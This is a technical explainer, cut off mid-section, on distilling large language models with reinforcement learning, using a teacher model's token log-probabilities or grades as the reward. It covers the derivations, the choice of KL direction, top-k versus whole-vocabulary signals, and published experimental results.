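# Reinforcement-learning distillation with a teacher model's scores as the reward

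## Distillation, policy gradients and the ways a teacher can supervise a student

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on signals from another model, the teacher. The student is usually smaller. Large language models are expensive to run, so a developer who can transfer most of one's skill to a much smaller model saves money on every answer. In the simplest method, the teacher writes answers to many prompts and the student learns to reproduce them.

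In reinforcement-learning distillation, the student writes the answers, the teacher scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the scores to make some of the student's choices more likely and others less likely. Newer kinds of distillation are now common in large projects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook its author keeps revising, lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models whose developers have used such methods.

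### One flawed response

Suppose the prompt is "A museum ticket costs 12 euros and children pay half. What do two adults and three children pay together?" The answer is 42 euros. A small model responds: "Two adults pay 24. Three children pay 3 × 12 = 36. The total is 60." The plan is sound and each multiplication is right, but the response uses the full price for the children.

A stronger model can help in three ways. It can write its own solution for the student to copy. It can return the probability it assigns to each token in the student's response, given everything before that token. Or it can grade the whole response, giving it 0, for example, or 4 out of 10 if the marking scheme allows credit for method.

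The written solution shows a correct path but doesn't identify the student's mistake. The teacher's probabilities show where it is. After "3 ×", the teacher's probability is mostly on "6", so the student's "12" is very unlikely. The final "60" is likely because 24 plus 36 is 60. The grade lowers the score for the whole response and doesn't show where the mistake is.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which a small Qwen3 model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model, gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The final answer was wrong but drew no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

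### Policies and supervised fine-tuning

A language model generates text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the response written so far. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats. A model viewed as a rule that turns a prefix into probabilities for the next token is called a policy. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the student's policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and let $x$ be the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the prefix before it.

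Training code works with the logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, one with probability 0.9 has about −0.11, and one with probability 0.02 has about −3.9. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a fixed set of example texts and raises the probability that the student gives them. For one example $y$ the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

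$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In distillation, $y$ is a text the teacher generated. Tokens to which the student already assigns high probability add almost nothing to the loss. If the teacher's solution contains a "6" to which the student gave a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the loss and has the largest effect on the parameter update.

SFT on a teacher's text is off-policy training because the text comes from a source other than the student. Training on responses sampled from the student's current version is on-policy. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that a response from an earlier version of the student goes stale as training continues, and that rescoring it with the teacher does not change which prefixes it contains.

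### Learning from a score

A grade comes with no target text. It is a number from outside the student, often from a program or another model, and it cannot be differentiated with respect to the student's parameters. Policy-gradient methods instead use the grade to adjust the probabilities of the text the student wrote. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE.

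The aim is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$, where $R(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and the sum runs over every possible response. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is an average over the student's own responses. A handful of samples therefore gives an estimate of it, and the reward enters only as a number to multiply by. In practice the algorithm samples a response, obtains its reward, works out a weight $A_t$ for each token and takes a small step of size $\alpha$:

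$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient term is the direction in which token $y_t$ becomes more probable. The weight $A_t$ is the advantage. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. (Set every advantage to 1 and take the text from the teacher, and the formula becomes the SFT update.)

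In plain REINFORCE with one reward at the end, every token in the response gets the same advantage, $R(y) - b$, where $b$ is called the baseline. In the museum sum, the update lowers the probability of the correct "24" along with that of the mistaken "12". It takes many samples for the updates to single out tokens that appear more often in failures than in successes. On-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's token probabilities on the student's text, gives each token its own advantage.

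Subtracting a baseline looks like tampering with the reward, but it leaves the expected update alone. If $b$ does not depend on which token $a$ the student samples, its average contribution at any position is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities always sum to one, but a good baseline reduces the noise. If a grader gives 6 to poor responses and 8 to good ones, training without a baseline strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled response, so which ones gain depends heavily on which happen to be sampled. With 7 subtracted from each score, training makes poor responses less likely and good ones more likely.

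When the student answers the same prompt several times, the average reward of the other responses can serve as the baseline for each response. This is the leave-one-out version of REINFORCE, which *Back to Basics* (2024) applies to language models. With four responses, one correct with reward 1 and three wrong with reward 0, the correct response has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1/3. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that response's reward, the condition under which *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) proves the estimate unbiased. Two more elaborate algorithms are now standard. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far one batch of data can move a token's probability, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares responses to the same prompt much as the leave-one-out method does.

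The reward can come from a verifier or a grading teacher. A verifier is a program that checks a response against a known answer or a test. A grading teacher reads the whole response and returns a grade, a preference or a score against a rubric. Developers train a reward model, often on people's choices between pairs of responses, to return a number for how good a response is. Reward hacking happens when training raises the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls.

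### Two measures of the gap between student and teacher

Distillation also needs a measure of how far the student stands from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. For a teacher with probabilities $q$ and a student with probabilities $p$ over the same options $a$,

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

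Forward KL is the average log-ratio of teacher probability to student probability over text sampled from the teacher. Reverse KL inverts the ratio and averages over text sampled from the student. Both are zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A prompt has two good answers, A and B, and a pool of bad ones, C. The teacher splits nearly all its probability between A and B. The student is too small to copy that split and can manage only one of two compromises: it can commit to A, or it can spread itself thinly, reaching both good answers while leaking a good deal of probability onto the bad ones. With natural logarithms the figures are:

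| | Answer A | Answer B | Bad answers C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Committed student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Spread-out student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The spread-out student has the lower forward KL and the committed student the lower reverse KL, because forward KL weights each answer by the teacher's probability and reverse KL weights it by the student's. The committed student hardly ever writes B, which the teacher would write about half the time, so B adds 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01), or about 1.91, to its forward KL but −0.04 to its reverse KL. The spread-out student writes bad answers much more often than the teacher would, so they add 0.40 × log(0.40/0.02), or about 1.20, to its reverse KL but −0.06 to its forward KL.

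A peak in a distribution is called a mode, so forward KL is called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". Song and Zheng illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a teacher distribution with two peaks. Forward KL produces a wide curve that covers both peaks and puts plenty of probability in the trough between them, while reverse KL produces one that covers a single peak. Both measures are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters most when the student is much weaker than the teacher.

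The small mode-seeking student gives a good answer 99 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the spread-out one, but it almost never gives answer B. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, saw this loss of variety when they distilled models that summarise news articles. Moving from forward towards reverse KL made the student's summaries less varied, though often better. Across their experiments, the best choice depended on the task.

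SFT on texts sampled from the teacher minimises the forward KL. Lambert shows that the SFT loss, averaged over such texts, equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution, and the student cannot change that entropy. On-policy distillation more often uses the reverse KL, which suits text sampled from the student. This pairing is common but not required, because the divergence used at each prefix can be chosen separately from the model that generates the prefixes. For example, Agarwal and colleagues define a loss that applies forward KL to the next-token probabilities at every prefix of a response sampled from the student.

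### The methods side by side

Thinking Machines sorts the methods by where the training text comes from and how dense the signal is, meaning how much of the text gets its own feedback.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the student learns from | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher text | Teacher (off-policy) | The teacher's token as the target at every position | Dense |
| Reinforcement learning from outcomes | Student (on-policy) | A reward from a verifier, a reward model or a grading teacher | Sparse: typically one number per response |
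| On-policy distillation | Student (on-policy) | The teacher's probabilities at every position | Dense |

In *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, Helwig compares SFT, outcome rewards and on-policy distillation using the example of a student that prefers algebraic proofs and a teacher that prefers geometric ones. SFT trains the student on geometric proofs, even if it keeps writing algebraic ones afterwards. An outcome reward indicates whether an algebraic attempt reached the right answer. On-policy distillation gives the student the teacher's probabilities for the next step of the algebraic proof it has begun.

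To get that finer signal, the developer needs access to the teacher's token probabilities. In Helwig's setup, the teacher and student must also share a vocabulary, which usually means picking both from the same family. Written solutions and grades are just text or numbers, so any teacher can supply them to any student.

Most of these ideas are older than chatbots. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana's group with showing earlier that a small model could learn what a large ensemble of models had learned. They trained the small network on all of the large one's probabilities, because even the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors without this help and 74 with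 it, while the large network made 67. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to translation by training the student on whole sentences that the teacher had translated, which is effectively SFT on teacher text. Training on the learner's own behaviour comes from imitation learning, where Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed an algorithm called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts, in one test by steering a car in a racing game, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. This keeps early mistakes from compounding. Agarwal and colleagues applied this scheme to language models in 2023, and in the same year a method called MiniLLM used a policy-gradient algorithm for distillation, minimizing reverse KL.

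## The teacher's log-probability as a reward for each token

At any one prefix, the gradient of the reverse KL is a policy gradient. Its advantage is the teacher's log-probability for the sampled token minus the student's.

### From a divergence to a reward

Fix a prefix, and let $p$ and $q$ again be the student's and the teacher's probabilities, now for the next token $a$. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the reverse KL splits into two sums:

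$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = -\Big[\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) + H(p)\Big]$$

The sum inside the brackets is the average teacher score of the tokens the student samples. The other term, $H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, is the student's entropy, which is zero when the student puts all its probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads out. Lowering the reverse KL therefore means raising the average teacher score plus the student's entropy. Based on this interpretation, *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats the teacher as an implicit reward model.

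The student's probabilities appear twice in the reverse KL, as the weights of the average and inside the logarithm, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\text{KL} = \sum_a p(a)\big[\log q(a)-\log p(a)\big]\nabla_\theta\log p(a)\;-\;\sum_a p(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(a)$$

The last sum amounts to an extra −1 in the weight of every token. That constant is the same whichever token the student samples, so it acts like a baseline and contributes nothing on average. What remains is a policy gradient with the advantage

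$$A_t = \log q(y_t) - \log p(y_t)$$

The advantage is positive when the teacher gives the token more probability than the student does, and negative when it gives less, whether or not the response is correct. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, point out that a token in a correct response gets a negative advantage whenever the student gives it more probability than the teacher does, and a token in a wrong response can get a positive one.

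The training code has to treat $A_t$ as a constant and not differentiate through it. Helwig explains that if a program differentiates the sampled log-ratio directly, the teacher has no effect on the update, because the teacher's log-probability does not depend on the student's parameters and its derivative is therefore zero. The verl library does not allow that configuration.

All of this holds at a fixed prefix. The formula leaves out a token's effect on which prefixes come after it, as Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*.

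### One update by hand

Suppose only three tokens can come next. The student gives "so" a probability of 0.7, "but" 0.2 and "and" 0.1. The teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The advantages are log(0.2/0.7) = −1.25 for "so", log(0.7/0.2) = +1.25 for "but", and 0 for "and", which has the same probability under both models. The reverse KL is 0.7 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 1.25, or 0.63.

A language model's last layer produces one raw number per token, the token's logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. If the student samples token $u$, a policy-gradient step of size $\alpha$ changes the logit of each token $v$ by

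$$\Delta z(v) = \alpha\,A(u)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=u]-p(v)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=u]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest. With $\alpha = 1$ there are three possible updates:

| Sampled token | How often | Advantage | Change to "so" | Change to "but" | Change to "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 70% | −1.25 | −0.38 | +0.25 | +0.13 |
| "but" | 20% | +1.25 | −0.88 | +1.00 | −0.13 |
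| "and" | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.63 | −0.44 | +0.38 | +0.06 |

The average advantage equals the negative of the reverse KL. The bottom row also follows from a shorter formula. The expected change to a token's logit is $p(v)\,(A(v) - \bar A)$, its probability times the amount by which its advantage exceeds the average.

The logit for "and" goes up (the +0.06 entry) even though student and teacher both give it a probability of 0.1. In the formula, its advantage of 0 is above the average of −0.63, so the logit rises. The table shows how this happens. In seven draws out of ten, the update lowers the probability of "so", and the softmax shares the lost probability between the other two tokens. In two draws out of ten, the update raises the probability of "but" and lowers the other two, which reverses only part of the gain for "and".

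So the update temporarily changes a probability that already matched the teacher's. Repeating the average update with $\alpha = 1$ raises the probability of "and" from 0.100 to 0.125 and then 0.129, before it falls to 0.120 on its way back to 0.1. Over the first two steps, the reverse KL falls from 0.63 to 0.30 to 0.10.

In a real model, an update can't change the logits at one position alone, because every position in every response shares the same parameters. Zhang and colleagues checked how often a sampled token's probability moved in the direction of its advantage. It nearly always did when they updated on a single position, but in ordinary training batches it did so only about 50 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance. Updates from other positions reinforced, cancelled or reversed the intended change, and a few positions had far more influence than the rest. In one batch, the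 token that ends the response had an advantage of −22.53 and accounted for 32 percent of all the cross-position influence among the 200 positions they examined. The hand calculation therefore describes what each position contributes to the update but doesn't predict its probabilities after the step.

### Leaving out the student's own term

If the teacher's log-probability is the only reward, with no entropy term, the best policy puts all its probability on the teacher's most likely token. The objective is then $\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$, an average of the teacher's fixed log-probabilities $\log q(a)$ weighted by the policy's probabilities $p(a)$. This average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value.

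In the example, a student that copied the teacher perfectly would get an average score of −0.80, while one that always wrote "but" would get −0.36. Training would therefore continue past the perfect copy, where the expected logit changes are still −0.16 for "so", +0.31 for "but" and −0.15 for "and". Including the student's own log-probability in the advantage makes every advantage zero at that point, so the updates stop.

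Practitioners often monitor the KL with an estimator called k3, which for a sampled token equals $1/r - 1 + \log r$, where $r$ is the student's probability divided by the teacher's. It has the right average and is less noisy than the plain log-ratio. *On-Policy Distillation Adventures* (Zhao, 2026) derives the correct weight for a family of divergences and shows that minus k3 is the wrong advantage for reverse KL. The error in minus k3 varies from token to token, so it doesn't cancel the way the constant −1 does.

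Since k3 is never negative, using minus k3 as the advantage makes every advantage zero or less. In the three-token example, "but" gets −1.25 and "so" gets −0.54. The expected update raises the probability of "so" and lowers that of "but", moving both away from the teacher's probabilities. In Zhao's pilot run, the student improved more slowly under k3 and eventually collapsed.

### The training loop

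Thinking Machines describes the method as a small change to existing reinforcement-learning code. Many such programs already penalise the student for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of its starting point. Putting the teacher in the place of the reference model gives on-policy distillation. A version with the clipped update from PPO looks like this:

```
for prompts in dataset:
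    responses, logp_old = student.sample(prompts)
    logp_teacher = teacher.score(prompts, responses)  # one forward pass
    advantage = logp_teacher - logp_old               # plain numbers

    for batch in split(responses):
        logp_new = student.score(batch)
        ratio = exp(logp_new - logp_old)
        limited = clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2)
        loss = -mean(min(ratio * advantage, limited * advantage))
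        student.update(loss)
```

The student writes the responses, which is the slow part because it generates one token at a time. The teacher can then compute its probabilities for all positions in parallel, in a single forward pass. A verifier can't score a response until it contains an answer. Here, each token has its own advantage, so, as Thinking Machines notes, a developer can cut responses short and still train on them.

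The clipping deals with stale data, since the inner loop takes several steps on one set of responses. The ratio measures how far each token's probability has moved since the student generated those responses. In the example, the probability of "so" fell from 0.70 to 0.53 in one large step, which gives a ratio of 0.76. This is below the limit of 0.8, so the loss stops pushing the probability down for the rest of this set of responses. Helwig lists 0.2 as verl's default margin on both sides and suggests 0.28 on the upper side in a sample configuration.

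Researchers differ on whether to keep the old reference model as well. Cui and colleagues keep a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, for moving away from the initial student. Helwig recommends turning this penalty off in most runs, because otherwise the student has two targets at once.

The training loop is short but breaks easily. Zhao ran a plain version, without clipping, on a Qwen3-4B-Base student with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. After about 120 steps, the logged estimate of the reverse KL dropped sharply to below zero, and accuracy collapsed with it. A true KL can't be negative, but the estimate is an average log-ratio, which can be negative if the samples don't come from the distribution whose probabilities go into the formula. The suspected cause was a mismatch of this kind. Developers generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and because of small numerical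 differences, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token from the same parameters. The most effective fix was to discard every token for which the two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two. The runs were exploratory and weren't repeated with different seeds, but the diagnosis fits the derivation, which assumes that the samples come from the student's own distribution.

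### One token, a few tokens or the whole vocabulary

The derivation averages over every possible next token, but the loop uses only the one the student sampled. Developers can also use any number of tokens in between. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three variants, which use the sampled token, a top-k subset or the full vocabulary, and notes that the first is the most common.

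The sampled-token signal is right on average but noisy for any single sample. The student learns from one row of the table above, though ideally it would learn from the bottom row. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) gives the variance of the sampled log-ratio at a prefix as $\sum_a p(a)\,(\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \text{KL})^2$. In the three-token example, the variance is 1.02, so the standard deviation is about 1.01, which is larger than the mean of 0.63.

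Using the whole vocabulary computes the bottom row directly. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Select*, write the exact derivative of the reverse KL with respect to a logit as $p(v)\,\big(\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - \text{KL}\big)$, which is the expected change from the worked update with its sign flipped. At a given prefix no sampling noise remains. (The prefixes themselves still come from sampled responses.)

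Using probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes much more memory than using only those of the sampled tokens. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens, so for a response of 8,192 tokens each model produces about 1.24 billion probabilities, which take up about 2.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. The sampled-token signal needs only 8,192 numbers from each model.

The top-k variant keeps only the $k$ tokens to which the student gives the highest probability, typically a few dozen at most. It rescales both models' probabilities to add up to 1 within that set and computes the reverse KL there. This removes the sampling noise with modest extra computation, but it changes the objective. With $k = 2$ in the example, the logit changes become −0.43, +0.43 and 0, close to the true ones. The difference is small here because both models leave the same 0.1 probability outside the set. If the teacher's most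 probable token is outside the student's top $k$, the loss does not directly raise that token's probability. With $k = 1$, both rescaled probabilities equal 1, so the divergence is always zero and the student learns nothing.

| Signal | Average gradient at a prefix | Sampling noise at a prefix | Teacher probabilities per position | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | Correct | High | 1 | Log-probability of a given token |
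| Student's top k | Biased | None | k | Log-probabilities of tokens the student picks |
| Whole vocabulary | Correct | None | About 150,000 for Qwen3 | All of the teacher's output probabilities, or the means to rebuild them |

Helwig explains that current inference servers return log-probabilities for the token in the text and for the teacher's own top tokens, but can't return them for an arbitrary list of tokens, such as the student's top $k$. verl therefore offers a forward KL over the teacher's top tokens but no reverse KL over the student's.

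Two methods correct the top-k bias with little extra computation. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the probabilities unscaled, computes the top tokens' contributions exactly, and adds the sampled token's contribution whenever it falls outside the top-k set. On average, these added contributions account for all the tokens outside the set. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead groups all the remaining tokens into one bucket and compares the two models' total probabilities for it. The bucket adds little to the KL, but removing it made the student worse.

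Miao and colleagues, Meng and colleagues, and Oh, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KL for a KL*, tested how much the choice of signal affects the finished student. Each group trained the same students with different signals and measured their average accuracy on mathematics problems. The groups' benchmarks and settings differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | Student | Sampled token | Top k | Whole vocabulary |
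|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.8 | 30.2 | 33.0 |
| Oh and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.9 | 42.8 | 45.1 |
| Oh and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B-Base | 29.9 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.2 | 31.9 | 32.9 |
| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 39.7 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| Meng and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.2 | 24.8 | – |
| Meng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.7 | 40.7 | – |

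Using the whole vocabulary beats using only the sampled token in every comparison, by roughly two to six points. The results for top-k are less consistent. It gains almost nothing over the sampled token in two of the three sets of experiments, but nearly five points in one row of the third. Meng and colleagues' correction added more than four points to plain top-k with both students, which suggests that the bias was lowering its scores there.

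Using the whole vocabulary could help by adding information about tokens the student didn't write, or simply by reducing noise. The best evidence on this comes from Oh and colleagues, who kept the sampled-token update and subtracted a baseline. The natural baseline is the average advantage, which elsewhere in reinforcement learning a developer has to estimate, often with another trained network. Here it is minus the reverse KL, which can be computed directly from the two models' probabilities. The baseline needs no derivatives, so it adds little computation. With it, the three students in the table scored 33.1, 45.4 and 32.9, as good as with the whole vocabulary or slightly better. The update still acted through one sampled token at a time, so noise probably caused most of the gap between the two methods.

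Oh and colleagues estimated the KL for the baseline from only the student's top five tokens and lost no accuracy. This top-k approximation biases the gradient when used as the loss but not when used as a baseline, because it doesn't depend on which token the student samples. A baseline of this kind isn't guaranteed to reduce noise at every prefix. In the three-token example, it raises the mean squared size of the logit update from 0.51 to 0.90. Over real training runs, though, the measured gradient variance fell by 45 to 74 percent.

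Other results agree on accuracy but not on how much the choice matters. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses a single model as both student and teacher, and reports scores of 84.1 and 60.0 with the whole vocabulary, compared with 82.1 and 57.3 with the sampled token. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reran its main experiments with a sampled KL and found the same patterns as with the full KL. The choice matters to a developer who wants the last few points, but perhaps not to a researcher comparing training recipes.

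The memory requirement is also less of an obstacle than the raw numbers suggest. Meng and colleagues left the whole-vocabulary method out of their experiments as too resource-intensive, but large developers use it routinely. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek chose it for its V4 models because single-token estimates gave noisy gradients and unstable training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes storing the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recomputing all the logits from it when they are needed. For a model such as Qwen3-4B, that output is 2,560 numbers per position, about a sixtieth of the vocabulary size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes whole-vocabulary distillation from more than 40 teachers as the last stage of that model's training.

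*LoongSage* (2026), a training framework that also transmits these internal outputs, reports peak memory about 17 gigabytes per GPU higher than in ordinary reinforcement learning, for a 30-billion-parameter student on one eight-GPU machine. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) computes the exact KL in slices of the vocabulary, so it never holds the whole table at once. Miao and colleagues compute the full correction for every token but backpropagate only through the tokens with the largest corrections. This cut the memory for the backward pass by 70.5 percent for a 4-billion-parameter student and sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Accuracy matched or exceeded that of the whole-vocabulary method in most of their comparisons, but it was 1.2 points lower in chemistry with the smaller student.

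### Differentiating the divergence directly

With all the probabilities at hand, a developer doesn't need the language of rewards at all. The divergence at each prefix is an ordinary differentiable function of the student's logits, and the program can minimise it like any other loss. This is the approach of Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), the method that Agarwal and colleagues introduced. Its objective is

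$$L_{\text{GKD}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{dataset}}\big[D(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\text{student}}\big[D(x,y)\big]$$

where $D(x,y)$ is the chosen divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions of $y$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the student data fraction. At each step the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it is no larger than $\lambda$, the student writes responses to a batch of prompts; otherwise the algorithm takes a batch of ready-made responses from the dataset. Either way the teacher supplies its probabilities at every prefix and the student takes a gradient step to reduce $D$. Agarwal and colleagues start from a student that has already been through SFT, because the teacher's feedback is of little use on gibberish.

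GKD does not differentiate through the sampling of the response and, like the reward derivation, treats the prefixes as given. So with $\lambda = 1$ and reverse KL as the divergence, its gradient at each prefix equals the whole-vocabulary policy gradient term by term. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) proves this identity but minimises the explicit KL because that gives the more accurate gradient.

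The main difference is that GKD can use other divergences, which matters most for tokens the student rarely writes. Suppose the student gives "so", "but" and "and" probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, while the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The two models nearly agree on "but" and differ greatly on "and", yet the expected reverse-KL update changes the logits by −0.18, +0.13 and +0.06. The logit for "and" rises less than half as much as the logit for "but", because the formula multiplies each token's update by the student's probability for that token.

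Under forward KL, the change to each logit is the teacher's probability minus the student's, which gives −0.70, +0.01 and +0.69. Zhang and colleagues stress that computing reverse KL over the whole vocabulary does not fix this weakness, because it removes only the noise. They propose switching to forward KL at prefixes where tokens that are likely under the teacher have low probability under the student.

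GKD also allows compromises between the two directions. The generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with a mixture of both, $m = \beta q + (1-\beta)p$:

$$\text{JSD}_\beta = \beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m) + (1-\beta)\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$$

The gradients of the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence resemble those of forward KL when $\beta$ is near 0 and those of reverse KL when $\beta$ is near 1. The divergence also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability, whereas KL can become infinite.

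A forward KL does not work as a reward, however, and Helwig warns against using one in a policy gradient. If student and teacher agree on the probability of the sampled token but the student overestimates some other token, the forward KL at that prefix is still positive, and the update would penalise the sampled token for a mismatch on other tokens.

Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026) set the two approaches against each other in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*. Their models read a text description of a traffic scene and write out a plan for the next three seconds, ending in six coordinates. The teacher is a Qwen3-8B model with SFT on driving data, and the students are Qwen3-1.7B models. One student trained with GKD and the other with the log-probability reward on sampled tokens. On 5,119 test scenes the results were:

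| | Average distance from the true path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.355 m | 0.101% |
| GKD student | 0.373 m | 0.138% |
| Log-probability reward student | 0.579 m | 0.363% |

The GKD student nearly matched a teacher about five times its size. The student trained with the reward did best after one pass through the data and then got worse, while the GKD student improved until the third pass.

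Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the gap to the richer signal from the full distribution, and they give a good example. When the next digit of a coordinate could reasonably be 3 or 4 but not 9, the teacher's full distribution shows this at once, whereas the reward covers only the digit the student wrote. They also describe the comparison as controlled, which is hard to accept because the students differed in other ways. The GKD student used a Jensen–Shannon divergence with $\beta = 0.5$, and half its training text was the correct answers from the dataset, which the other student never trained on. The other student sampled its responses at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier, so its samples did not come from the policy the derivation assumes. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. The mathematics experiments are a better guide to the effect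 of the full distribution by itself because they vary little besides the signal, and there the gain was a few points of accuracy.

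## Counting the effect of a token on later tokens

A token affects the reverse KL through its own log-ratio and by becoming part of the prefix for every later token. The per-token advantage covers only the token's own log-ratio. A developer can also credit each token with the log-ratios of the tokens after it, which matches the reverse KL more closely but makes the training signal much noisier.

### Two objectives with the same value

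Let $r_t$ be the log-ratio of token $y_t$, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. The reverse KL over whole responses of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

Summing the reverse KL at every prefix of a response and averaging over the student's responses gives the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole responses, but per-token and whole-response training use different gradients. Per-token training holds the sampled prefixes fixed and improves the student's next-token probabilities at each of them. Whole-response training also accounts for how a change in the student alters the prefixes it reaches. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* states that the sampled-token update is unbiased for the per-token objective but biased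 for the whole-response one.

Suppose a student can start solving a quadratic equation with token A, which leads to the standard formula, or token B, which leads to factoring. The student and the teacher both give each token a probability of 0.5. After A, the student continues exactly as the teacher would. After B, the student's next token has an expected log-ratio of −2, as it would if the student nearly always wrote a token to which the teacher gives a probability of about 0.135. The response then ends.

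| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the token itself | 0 | 0 |
| Expected log-ratio of the next token | 0 | −2 |
| Expected logit change, per-token objective | 0 | 0 |
| Expected logit change, whole-response objective | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The last two rows use the earlier formula, which multiplies a token's probability by the amount its advantage exceeds the average. The per-token objective doesn't change the probabilities at the first choice because the models already agree there. Under the whole-response objective, the advantages are 0 and −2, with an average of −1, so one step with $\alpha = 1$ raises the student's probability of A from 0.5 to 0.73.

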